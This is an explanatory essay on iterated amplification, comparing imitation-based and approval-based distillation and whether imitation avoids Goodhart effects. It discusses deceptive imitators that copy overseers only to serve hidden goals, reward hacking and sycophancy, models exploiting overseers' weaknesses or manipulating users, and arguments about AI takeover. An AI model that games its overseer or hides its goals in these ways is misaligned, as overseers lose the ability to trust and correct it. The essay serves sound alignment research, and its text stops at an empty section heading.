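# Does distillation by imitation escape the dangers of optimisation?

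## Iterated amplification and the two ways to distil an overseer

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training AI systems to do work that people can neither do themselves nor reliably judge. Most training depends on a person or program that can supply right answers or at least grade the model's attempts. Nobody can do either very well for a question like which of two transit systems a city should build, and waiting to see how the systems turn out would take a decade. Iterated amplification gets around this by having a person work on the question with several copies of the model in training. The next version of the model learns from what they produce, the person then works with copies of that version, and the cycle repeats.

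Paul Christiano developed the idea in blog posts from about 2015 on. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) then described it formally and reported a first set of experiments. Safety was a large part of the motive. When the real goal is too complicated to score, developers use something they can measure instead, and a system that optimises hard for that measure can undermine the goal. In the paper's example, a system that maximises user-reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

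The cycle doesn't specify whether the new model should learn to give the answers the team would give or answers the team would rate highly. Some researchers think this choice matters a great deal, because a model that only copies the team's answers has no rating to game.

### One round, and the next

Christiano and colleagues use the transit question as an example, asking which of two designs is better. The person first writes down smaller questions about how useful each design is, what it will cost in total and what could go wrong with it. A separate copy of the current model answers each one. The person then combines the answers into a verdict, which requires facts and also value judgements, such as how to weigh one benefit against another and which risks are acceptable.

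The *overseer* is the person, alone or with copies of the model, who provides the answers or judgements that train the next model. *Amplification* makes the overseer stronger by letting the person split a question among many copies. The team's answers are better than one copy's snap judgement but slow and expensive to produce. In *distillation*, developers therefore collect many questions with the team's final answers and train a single model to go from question to answer in one step. The training data leaves out the sub-questions, and as Christiano and colleagues note, the trained model may solve the task in a totally different way from the person's split.

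In the next round, the same person has better helpers. Earlier, somebody had to split the usefulness question into smaller ones: which routes and groups of users each design serves badly, how many passengers it can carry, and how often it will run late. The new model can answer the whole usefulness question about as well as splitting it did. The person can therefore hand out bigger sub-questions and focus on combining the answers, and the next model trains on the result. At the start of the process, the model's answers are noise, so the first overseer is effectively an unaided person.

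According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, iterated amplification assumes that a person can identify the smaller components of a task and can do the smallest tasks directly, such as telling whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. Splitting up the task does not have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model together do 10% better than one copy alone, the next model can still learn from their work.

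The 2018 experiments tested whether the loop runs stably, but not whether people can do the splitting, because a hand-coded algorithm stood in for the person. The five toy tasks included finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 and working out where an item lands after dozens of repetitions of the same shuffle. To find the result of 40 repetitions, for example, the algorithm asked for the result of 20, then asked for 20 more from there. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a comparison model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm, depending on the task, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct examples.

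That is decent evidence that a model can track a target that changes as the model improves. It is not evidence about transit systems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 post, rejects the whole family of algorithms as unlikely to work very well (IDA, short for iterated distillation and amplification, is another name for the scheme). But how well a method works is a separate question from whether it is safe, so the safety claim has to be judged on its own.

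### HCH, the limit of copying

Suppose that every distillation is a perfect copy and that the person always asks three sub-questions. The first model then behaves like one person working alone. The second behaves like a person with three helpers, or four people in all. The third behaves like a group of 13 people, the fourth like 40 and the tenth like 29,524. Each person in the group sees only their own piece of the problem.

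Carry on without end and the result is a person who can consult copies of the same person, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gives a compact definition. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a person answering questions with access to a model $M$. HCH is then a fixed point of that operation:

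$$\mathrm{HCH} = \mathrm{Amp}(\mathrm{HCH})$$

Once the model is HCH, training it to copy the person who consults it changes nothing. Nobody will ever build HCH, since, as Hubinger points out, copying reaches it only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and an infinitely long training run. HCH is useful because it defines the limit that the copying approaches.

The answer may be a little less definite than it looks. A commenter on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) observed that a process like this probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. For example, if the person passes each question to the model and repeats its answer, any model satisfies the equation. This problem goes away if every sub-question is smaller than the question it came from and the person answers the smallest ones unaided, but the equation alone does not require people to behave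 this way.

### Two training objectives

*Imitation-based distillation* trains the model to give the answers the overseer would give. When used inside iterated amplification, it is called *imitative amplification*, and the resulting model is the *imitator*. *Approval-based distillation* trains the model to give answers the overseer rates highly. Let $q$ be a question from a training set $D$ and $a$ an answer. Let $O(a \mid q)$ be the probability that the overseer gives answer $a$, and $p_\theta(a \mid q)$ the probability that the model gives it, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Let $R(q,a)$ be the score the overseer would assign to $a$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ denote an average.

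| | Imitation-based | Approval-based |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | minimise $-\mathbb{E}_{q \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim O(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\log p_\theta(a \mid q)\right]$ | maximise $\mathbb{E}_{q \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[R(q,a)\right]$ |
| Who writes the answer $a$ | the overseer | the model |
| What the overseer supplies | an answer | a score for the model's answer |
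| What a perfect model does | gives each answer as often as the overseer would | gives only top-scoring answers |

The imitation objective is the *cross-entropy* between overseer and model, and adjusting a model to reduce it is called *likelihood training*. The penalty grows as the probability the model gave the overseer's actual answer falls. It is zero if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. These values are in nats, the unit of information when using natural logarithms.

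Some of that penalty is unavoidable, because overseers are not perfectly predictable. Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = \text{the overseer's own unpredictability} + \mathrm{KL}(O \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The second part is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the overseer's, which is zero only when they are the same. Changing the model doesn't affect the first part, so reducing cross-entropy is equivalent to reducing KL divergence. Suppose the overseer prefers transit design A in 80 sessions out of 100 and design B in the other 20. Even a perfect imitator has an average cross-entropy of 0.50 nats. A model that gives each design a 50% probability has a cross-entropy of 0.69, so its KL divergence is 0.19. A model that gives A a 99% probability has a cross-entropy of 0.93 and a KL divergence of 0.43. It favours the design the overseer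 usually prefers, but it does worse than the 50% model because the objective measures how well a model matches the overseer's whole distribution of answers. By contrast, if the overseer scores A even slightly above B, the model that maximises approval says A every time.

In practice, both methods train the model through small changes to $\theta$, and the two updates are surprisingly similar. Imitation takes an answer from the overseer and shifts $\theta$ in the direction $\nabla \log p_\theta(a \mid q)$, which makes that answer more likely. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) gives the standard update for approval, which takes an answer from the model and shifts $\theta$ by the same expression multiplied by the overseer's score. So under approval the model tries out answers, and training reinforces those that score well, including ones no overseer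 would have written. Wei Dai warned in the comments on the post that if the overseer has any exploitable weakness and training runs for long enough, the model will eventually stumble on an answer that exploits it, and the high score will make that answer more common.

The 2018 experiments used imitation, but Christiano and colleagues already suspected that many important applications would need a learned score for the model to maximise, so approval was not a later corruption of the original plan. In the same discussion of William_S's post, Christiano wrote that the distillation step he usually has in mind is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score.

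Ordinary chatbots are also trained on approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the usual method, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is then trained to raise the predicted reward without drifting too far from a fixed earlier model. The paper examines how this can lead to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Approval-based amplification gives the human rater AI assistance, which should make the rater harder to fool, but the model has the same incentive to fool the rater because it is still rewarded for approval.

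The two objectives have different limits. The limit of imitation is HCH, a tree made up entirely of people. For approval-based amplification, Hubinger derives a tree in which people alternate with models, each of which maximises the approval of the part of the tree below it. Anyone vouching for that tree has to predict how a great many approval-maximisers behave. Hubinger allows an exception if people score an answer purely by its distance from what they would have said before seeing it, in which case the limit is again HCH.

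### Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the general name for what goes wrong with scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In a *Goodhart effect*, a measure stops tracking what it stood for once something optimises hard against it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind this effect (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial).

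*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model chooses among three answers with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score used in training is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature, and the third answer has so much of that feature that it scores highest. Nobody would notice this from ordinary samples, because the third answer rarely comes up and the better of the two common answers scores higher than the other. Average acceptability at this stage is 0.74.

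A little optimisation for the score helps, because it mostly shifts weight from the second answer to the first. A lot of optimisation makes the model give the third answer every time, and average acceptability falls to 0.4 even though the average score keeps rising. Real reward models have the same problem. According to the book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually reduce performance as measured by a stronger reward model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, or roughly on how common wildly overrated answers are, and in some cases further optimisation is useless rather than harmful.

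### Outer alignment, inner alignment and learned optimisers

A model can go wrong because developers chose a bad score, but it can also go wrong when they chose a good one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard names for these problems. *Outer alignment* is the problem of matching the training objective to what the programmers intend. *Inner alignment* is the problem of matching the objective a model actually pursues to the training objective.

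The inner problem arises only if the model pursues an objective, which for Hubinger and colleagues means that it is an optimiser. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the search for a design that would hold water was done by the person who designed it. A *learned optimiser* is a trained model, or part of one, that itself does this kind of search. Much of the literature calls it a "mesa-optimiser", from a Greek word for "below", because the search happens one level below the training process.

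Their toy case is an agent that learns to reach doors in a maze where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may competently navigate to a red object instead of a door.

This matters for imitators because cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities a model gives to answers. Two models that give the same probabilities on every training question get the same penalty, even if only one of them contains a learned optimiser. Hubinger made the general point in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP that developers cannot use behaviour in training to distinguish two models that match there but would diverge elsewhere, so which one they get depends on the kinds of internal mechanism the training process favours. For imitative amplification, then, the outer question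 is whether people should want to copy the overseer, and in the limit HCH, and the inner question is whether training has produced a copy.

### The claim and the ways it could fail

The case for imitation goes like this. If the overseer is trustworthy, and the model trains only to give the overseer's answers, then there is no rating for it to inflate. All the pressure of training points towards the behaviour of people, and the worst that should come of falling short is a clumsy copy. The question is how much of this holds for finite models, real overseers and many rounds of training. It could fail in several separate ways:

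- No real imitator is exact. A small average divergence can hide rare answers that do serious damage, and errors can build up from round to round.
- The overseer may be doing the dangerous thing already. William_S notes that a person who may do anything they like can search over all possible answers for the one that the team rates highest, and a faithful copy of that person reproduces the result.
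- People plan, and copying a good planner may take a model that plans, with an objective that only resembles the original's.
- An imitator might copy the overseer during training only because doing so serves some other goal.
- Questions in use will differ from questions in training, and either the overseer or the imitator may handle the new ones badly.
- Distillation might pass a teacher's flaws on to the student, or create flaws that the teacher never had.
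- The copying objective is itself a number that training pushes on. Hubinger raises the possibility of a model that makes its answers simpler, and so less useful, because the person who reads them then becomes easier to predict.

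## Why imitation is said to avoid Goodhart effects

The argument for imitation starts from an idealised model that has nothing left to learn. Hubinger compares training objectives by asking what a model would be like if it scored perfectly on them. He calls a loss function, the number that training tries to reduce, *outer aligned at optimum* if every model that minimises it is at least trying to do what people want. In symbols, a loss $L$ passes if

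$$L(M) = \min_{M'} L(M') \;\Longrightarrow\; M \text{ is trying to do what people want}$$

where $M'$ ranges over all possible models. The word "trying" leaves room for honest mistakes. HCH would get plenty of things wrong, as people do, and Hubinger still wants to count it as aligned.

Hubinger cares which model would minimise the loss, even though no developer will ever reach that minimum, because training methods keep improving. A loss may give good results today only because today's models are bad at minimising it, and better training would then produce kinds of models that nobody has examined. If the model that minimises the loss is a good one, better training at least moves towards a good model. Hubinger thinks this makes Goodhart effects much less likely, though he doesn't offer it as a guarantee.

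### Known and unknown optima

The optimum of imitative amplification is HCH. Hubinger hopes that because HCH contains only people, and developers can control what those people do, all the optimisation in it will come from people too. Nobody has seen HCH, but its parts are familiar, and one can reason about how they would interact.

For approval-based amplification, the optimum is the mixed tree of people and approval-maximising models, which is much harder to reason about. Hubinger makes an exception for people who rate an answer only by how far it is from their own. He doubts this would work in practice, because the rater still reads the model's answer, which may change how they think about the rating.

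He has a similar worry about debate, a training method in which two models argue against each other in front of a human judge. A false claim can be easier to defend than a true one, perhaps because it offers fewer points to attack. More fundamentally, nobody knows what perfect play looks like, and someone would have to analyse a superhuman contest over arbitrary strings of text to vouch for it.

An unknown optimum could still be fine, so this argument is about what people can establish in advance. Copying doesn't guarantee outer alignment either. In his 2020 survey, Hubinger considers a model trained to predict some large body of data and judges that perfect prediction is probably *not* outer aligned. Christiano had argued that an ideal predictor, which considers every possible explanation of its data, might give weight to explanations that contain deceptive agents. Hubinger adds that this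 argument relies on a limit no computer can reach, and that practical approximations could be completely fine. Still, low prediction error isn't enough to make a model safe, so the case for imitative amplification depends on what is being copied.

### One question, three answers

Suppose an overseer would answer a question in one of three ways, A, B or C. C has a serious flaw, but it is so persuasive that the overseer would miss the flaw when rating it.

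| Answer | How often the overseer gives it | Rating the overseer would give it | Perfect imitator | Approval maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.299 | 0.5 | 0.299 | 0 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 1 |

The approval maximiser always gives C, while the perfect imitator gives it one time in a thousand. Anyone who looked only at ratings would prefer the maximiser, which averages 0.95 against the imitator's 0.71.

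Likelihood training has the opposite effect. The perfect imitator has a cross-entropy of 0.62 nats, all of it due to the overseer's own unpredictability. A model that gave C 998 times in a thousand, and A and B once each, would have a cross-entropy of 6.90 nats. The overseer's weakness for C is the same under both kinds of training, but only approval training rewards the model for exploiting it.

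A little optimisation helps but a lot does harm, as in the earlier example of a flawed score. Suppose a developer draws several answers from the perfect imitator and keeps the one the overseer rates highest. With 10 draws, the result is A about 99% of the time, which is better than the overseer does alone. The result is C about 10% of the time with 100 draws, and 63% of the time with 1,000.

### Which Goodhart effects drop out

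*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the four kinds of Goodhart effect by how a measure diverges from a goal. Hubinger thinks that alignment at optimum almost entirely rules out extremal and causal effects. Regressional and adversarial effects disappear at the optimum, but either can affect a model before it gets there.

In an *extremal* effect, selecting for high scores leads to cases where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who uses it to predict storm damage will do well on ordinary days but underestimate the damage from a hurricane.

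A *causal* Goodhart effect occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't raise the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from approval training. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better.

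Hubinger sets these two aside because people know that the relationship between measure and goal holds at the extreme. The overseer would get the best possible score on the copying objective, since no model can be more like the overseer than an exact copy. In the example, C gets the highest rating, while a model that says A seven times in ten gets the highest score on the copying objective.

A *regressional* effect can arise from noise alone. If the measure is the goal plus random error, selecting for a high measure also selects for errors that happen to raise it. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. Hubinger expects the problem in an imitator to be a learned objective that merely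 correlates with copying the overseer, as "reach something red" correlated with "reach a door" in the maze.

An *adversarial* effect involves another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with the possibly legendary story of colonial India, where a bounty on cobras led people to breed them for the reward. In imitation, the other agent would be a deceptive imitator, which copies the overseer during training only because this serves some other goal. Experiments on reward models provide little evidence about that danger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect to capture adversarial effects, because its models were not powerful enough to carry out such strategies, and it warned that its trends might no longer hold for models that were powerful enough.

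The two kinds of Goodhart effect that Hubinger sets aside come from choosing a bad objective, while the two that remain come from what training finds. Imitation therefore deals with much of the outer alignment problem but leaves the inner one. Hubinger acknowledges this for finite training data, which he expects developers to handle with inner alignment techniques.

### Overfitting as the nearest thing to reward hacking

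*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says the only equivalent in imitation is overfitting, which it describes as relatively benign. A model *overfits* when it learns chance details of its training examples along with the pattern behind them.

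In the three-answer example, suppose developers record 1,000 of the overseer's answers. C appears once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all and a 26% chance that it appears at least twice. A model that memorised these frequencies might never give C, or might give it twice as often as it should. Neither error would come from a search for C, and collecting more answers would shrink both.

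El-Mhamdi and Hoang count overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, where the measure is performance on the training examples and the goal is performance on questions in general. Imitation can overfit, so the claim that it avoids Goodhart effects is false if taken literally. The more careful claim is that its Goodhart effects are mild, because training pushes the model towards what the overseer happened to say rather than towards what would fool the overseer.

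The FAR.AI essay compares several training methods by how able a model is to exploit the system that trains or checks it, and how much incentive training gives it to do so. It rates the incentive as high for training on a learned reward model and for debate and similar schemes, but low for plain imitation. It rates the overall risk of exploitation as high for the first two and low to medium for imitation. These ratings are subjective, and the essay mentions one exception to imitation's lower risk, which is that a learned optimiser might arise inside the imitator. It also points out that imitation limits performance to around human level, a ceiling that amplification is supposed to remove.

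### X and only X

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of Christiano's approach, granted the central point about imitation in 2018. He worried about what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Developers can often test whether a system does X, but rarely whether it does only X.

His example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Developers can run it on scrambled cubes, check that it solves them and count the moves. But the program would still get full marks if it also manipulated the computer's memory so that the hardware sent out mobile-phone signals. A careless team can reward cube-solving and let training run, while a careful team has to work out how to exclude every hidden behaviour, including ones nobody has thought of.

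Yudkowsky accepted that exact imitation of a person would avoid this problem completely, because the copy's outputs would have the same properties as the person's. If the person would never hide a transmitter in a cube solver, neither would the copy. He named people he would trust in that role, including Christiano.

But the concession covers only exact imitation, and Yudkowsky said it wasn't obvious to him how quickly the protection fades as copies get worse. Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, agreed that a perfect copy would avoid the problem, but he thought one implausible and said the safety of his approach did not depend on it. He hoped instead that a stronger overseer could inspect a weaker model's reasoning for undesirable side effects, and that developers could find the situations in which a model would behave badly. This is awkward for the strongest version of the argument,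 which relies on exact copying.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raises a different doubt in *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*. He finds the insight about imitation somewhat compelling, but less so than he used to, because he now thinks the line between imitation learning and reinforcement learning is blurry. Common practice blurs it. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe leading language models as reinforcement learners trained to stay close, in KL divergence, to a purely predictive model. They argue that staying close to an imitator of a trusted policy does not reliably restrain a model that developers then optimise for reward.

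The three-answer example shows how that could happen. A model that always says C has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the perfect imitator, because the imitator says C about once in a thousand answers. A limit of seven nats would therefore allow the worst possible behaviour on this question. Any safety that imitation provides applies only to models that developers train by imitation and then don't train further.

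### Same answers, different side effects

One objection to Hubinger's definition is that a loss usually depends only on a model's answers. For any model that answers perfectly, there could be a second model that gives the same answers but hacks its computer's operating system before each one. The second model also minimises the loss, but it is clearly not doing what people want. If the definition covers all possible models, then no loss that depends only on answers is outer aligned at optimum, and imitation has no special status.

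Hubinger replies by counting every channel through which a model can affect the world as part of its output. On that reading the two models do differ. But ordinary likelihood training doesn't measure those other channels, so the reply works only for a loss that developers don't use. Restricting the definition to models that developers might realistically train would also help. As Cohen and Hutter point out in a defence of imitation, engineers take great care to build computers in which a running calculation affects nothing outside the computer until it produces an output.

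The hacking case is far-fetched for present systems, but the objection is right that the argument from exact copying has a limit. Exact copying guarantees X-and-only-X for the answers but not for the computation that produces them, which could include work that no person does when answering the question.

### Whether HCH is aligned

The case also depends on HCH being worth copying. Hubinger is fairly sceptical of arguments that it isn't. He says that HCH is a group of people, and that developers can give those people careful instructions, such as not to carry out the steps of an arbitrary computer program by hand.

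Yudkowsky's main objection is that a system with good parts need not be good as a whole. He borrows John Searle's thought experiment about a person who speaks only English and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The person and the rules together may hold a conversation in Chinese, but the person can't use it to order the food they like. Someone in HCH may be in a similar position, because they work briefly on one small piece and their decency can guide only what they understand. If the group invents a technique that none of its members understand, nobody can notice that the group is using it badly.

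Christiano answered that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures. He wants to start with agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He said this does not mean inferring a good whole from good parts. He conceded that a group of aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and said the real disagreement is about whether people can split up difficult thinking in a way that avoids it. He hoped to settle that with experiments on simple tasks.

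Harmful pressure could also build up without anyone intending it. Hubinger says the design has to keep out *memetic selection*, the tendency of ideas to spread because they are good at spreading, whether or not they are true. Suppose each person in a tree puts the same question to three others and passes up the answer they would rate highest, while the people at the bottom write answers with the probabilities in the table above. One layer of choosing raises the chance of C from 0.1% to 0.3%. After five layers it is 22%, and after seven it is 89%. An exact imitation of the seven-layer tree would therefore usually answer C, even though everyone in the tree is honest and doing their best.

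If each person is instead told to pass an answer up only when at least two of the three agree on it, a single layer cuts the chance of C to about three in a million. This supports Hubinger's reply that instructions can make HCH safe. But the same rule would also throw out a correct insight that only one person in a thousand would have.

Critics pointed out that developers could make HCH perfectly safe by telling everyone in it to answer simple arithmetic questions and refuse everything else. They argued that calling HCH aligned therefore means little unless someone says how useful it has to be. Hubinger accepted this and restated his view, saying that a tree of actual people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. This is a much weaker claim than that a useful HCH would be safe. People who want to build a powerful system will be tempted to relax any instructions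 that limit it, perhaps including a ban on searching for high-scoring answers.

Researchers at FAR.AI also think the tree adds risk, and they rate imitative amplification as medium risk, above plain imitation. The incentive to exploit is still low, because the person or model asking the questions has reason to avoid those likely to produce bad answers. But copies of a model are well placed to identify their own weaknesses, and one adversarial answer could "infect" the rest of the tree.

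### From one person to a very large group

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, offer an argument that doesn't mention HCH. They write, "No human has ever gained total control over humanity," and argue that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An AI system that took control and let humanity die out would differ from humans in both respects, so it would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell apart from a human. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, it probably won't do this. They conclude that anyone who predicts otherwise needs to give a rigorous argument, and they rebut six attempts at one.

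Stronger training makes an approval maximiser better at producing flawed but persuasive output, which is the usual worry about optimisation, but it should make an imitator more like a person. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof where Cohen and Hutter put it, at least for a system that copies individual people.

The first half is weaker than the second. No human has ever taken total control, but no human has had a realistic chance to, so history is little evidence of what people would do if they could. Some would surely try to rule everyone else. The second half is more plausible because even a would-be tyrant usually wants subjects, but it protects only against extinction. Defenders of imitation can reply that there would be many imitators, that none would become all-powerful overnight, and that they would keep one another in check. That may well be right, but it depends on how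 power is spread through society as well as on the imitator being a good copy.

Amplification makes the argument still harder to apply. In the first round it applies unchanged, because the overseer is an unaided person. By the tenth round, the model in the earlier example stands in for a group of 29,524 copies of one person. No such group has ever existed, so there is no record of how it would behave. A model could imitate the group faithfully and still do something no human has ever done.

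Some of the reassurance carries over, because a real person still writes the training answers in every round. If none of those answers amounts to a bid for power, a good imitator shouldn't make one on similar questions. But the evidence is then one assisted person's behaviour on the questions developers thought to ask, which is much less evidence than the whole of human history provides.

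## What inexact imitation gives up

Hubinger's argument is about a model that imitates perfectly. Every model that developers train imitates imperfectly, and even a nearly perfect score on the copying objective guarantees little about rare answers.

The overseer in the earlier example gives answer A 70% of the time, answer B 29.9% of the time, and the persuasive but seriously flawed answer C 0.1% of the time. Suppose an imitator gives C 10% of the time, with A and B scaled down in proportion. It makes the dangerous mistake a hundred times as often as the overseer, yet its KL divergence from the overseer is only about 0.1 nats.

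| How often the imitator gives C | KL divergence from the overseer | Overseer's answers needed to favour an exact copy by 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (exact copy) | 0 | does not apply |
| 1.4% | 0.01 nats | about 660 |
| 10% | 0.10 nats | about 70 |

The penalty is small because cross-entropy is an average over the answers the overseer gives, and the overseer nearly always gives A or B. The 10% imitator makes A and B about a tenth less likely than it should, which raises its cross-entropy. The increase is the same whether the missing probability goes to a harmful answer or a harmless one.

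Suppose the overseer never gives C at all, and the imitator's divergence on the question is $\delta$ nats. Then all that follows about $c$, the imitator's probability of giving C, is

$$c \le 1 - e^{-\delta}$$

which for small $\delta$ is roughly $\delta$ itself. To be sure from the loss alone that C turns up less than once in a million answers, developers would need a divergence below about a millionth of a nat. They have no realistic way to measure that, partly because they don't know how unpredictable the overseer is. A loss of 0.63 nats could come from an exact copy of one overseer or from a 1.4% imitator of a slightly more predictable one. Averaging over questions hides even more. An imitator that is perfect on 99 questions in 100, and gives C almost every time on the hundredth, has an average divergence of about 0.06.

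The calculation shows only that low average loss can't rule out the dangerous case, not that this case is likely. Likelihood training doesn't particularly push errors towards C, and most of them will probably be bad answers rather than dangerous ones.

Developers can also look for rare answers directly. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, plain sampling would need about 10,000 answers to find one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer samples. It alters a model to make harmful answers common, samples from the altered model, and then reweights the results by how likely the original model was to produce them. This gives estimates of probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to prompts, looking for ones that make a model use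 extreme amounts of resources. Its estimates for 12 models vary a lot with the model and the kind of prompts people are assumed to send. These methods help when someone can recognise the harmful answer, so C is a harder case because the overseer misses its flaw.

### Which errors are harmless

Yudkowsky's 2018 exchange with Christiano was largely about how fast safety degrades as a copy gets worse. Yudkowsky thought this depended on the kind of error. If a copy of Christiano were exactly like him but five IQ points duller, Yudkowsky would still be fairly confident that it wouldn't hide anything nasty in its work. If the copy's outputs were only numerically close to Christiano's, he expected the protection to vanish quickly, since a clever adversary can do a lot with small changes. If the copy only had to be good enough that people couldn't tell it from the original, he saw no protection against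 harms that people can't detect.

He also doubted that anyone could get a good copy without first building something dangerous. It is harder to imitate the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku well enough to fool a scholar than to beat him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, a system that imitates people convincingly has all their abilities as well as its own, so it may be smarter than any of them. Developers would then need some reason to trust this system to imitate faithfully, which is close to the problem they started with.

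Testing the system against real people would be slow. Yudkowsky imagined a predictor that reserves a millionth of its probability for messages that would do damage. Each comparison with a real person lowers its odds against an honest predictor by about a millionth. By the same arithmetic as in the table, a million comparisons lower them by a factor of 2.7, and reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it takes about seven million, each requiring a day of somebody's thinking. Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer procedure would need only a constant number of samples per bad predictor. He didn't say what the procedure was, but he considered finding it a tricky maths problem of a kind people are good at.

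Christiano didn't expect perfect copies either, so he relied on training for the worst case and on *informed oversight*, his name for having a stronger overseer inspect a weaker model's reasoning. He hoped that with both, imperfect imitators would "mess up all over the place" without doing any harmful optimisation. He said that if someone convinced him that either one was impossible, he would largely conclude that his approach was doomed.

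A commenter who had argued about this with Christiano in person described a thought experiment about whether people, after reasonable training, could be useful assistants to aliens without causing a catastrophe. The commenter doubted it at first, because there would be so many alien details to get wrong, but later warmed to the idea, reasoning that there aren't that many ways to cause an existential catastrophe and most are fairly easy to see coming. If so, an imitator could be wrong about a great deal and still avoid causing one.

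Researchers also disagree about how much extra work accurate imitation takes. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 online discussion started by Michael Cohen, Wei Dai argued that a safe imitator has to meet a narrower specification than a generally capable AI and needs more specialised data. A capable AI can model people in only as much detail as its task requires, while an imitator has to spend effort on quirks that don't matter. Cohen replied that an AI able to take over the world would also need to model people's strategic thinking, and that an imitator could safely get the quirks wrong.

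Cohen's design also tries to control accuracy on each question. His imitator keeps a weighted set of hypotheses about how people act, and it hands control back to people whenever the expected information gain from observing them exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. Whenever it acts alone, its divergence from the true human policy is below $\varepsilon$ divided by the weight on the correct hypothesis, which must be in the set. With a threshold of 0.0001 and a weight of 1%, the bound is 0.01 nats. That would still allow the 1.4% imitator, but it is an improvement because it applies to every question and not just to the average.

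### The robot that only copies failure

Christiano's main objection to copying concerns an imitator that can't match the overseer, unlike the earlier cases, where it could have but didn't. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, he considers a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds. It can knock the pile over just as the person does.

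By several natural definitions, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because that makes it most likely to do the same thing as the person and hardest to tell apart from them. Everyone wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. Training on approval would fix this immediately, because any rater would prefer a slow success to a collapse. Christiano concluded that falling back on maximisation was sensible, though he still thought it worth trying to repair direct imitation.

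Cohen was unconvinced. In *Just Imitate Humans?* he accepted that an imitator with too little data, or a poor approximation to ideal prediction, could fail like this. But he expected it to learn whatever human abilities it could, and thought that wanting it simply to solve the task was wishing for a safe general AI. The robot counts against this reply because it is able to stack blocks, but the copying objective gives it no incentive to.

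Other readers suggested that, if the obstacle is physical, the person could demonstrate by operating the robot's arm, so that the demonstrations are slow too. Alternatively, developers could measure closeness in a way that puts a slow success closer to a fast success than to a collapse. This seems workable for blocks, but it is much harder for written answers, because nobody has a good general measure of how much two answers differ in the ways that matter.

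Christiano later explained that the essay was mostly about copying an amplified overseer, and the objection is strongest in that case. Each round makes the overseer more capable, so if the student stays the same size, the overseer will eventually do things the student can't. Suppose the overseer usually settles a transit question with a long cost calculation but occasionally gives up. A student that can't do the calculation can still imitate giving up. Or it may copy the layout of the calculation and confidently fill in the wrong numbers.

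### Two ways to measure closeness

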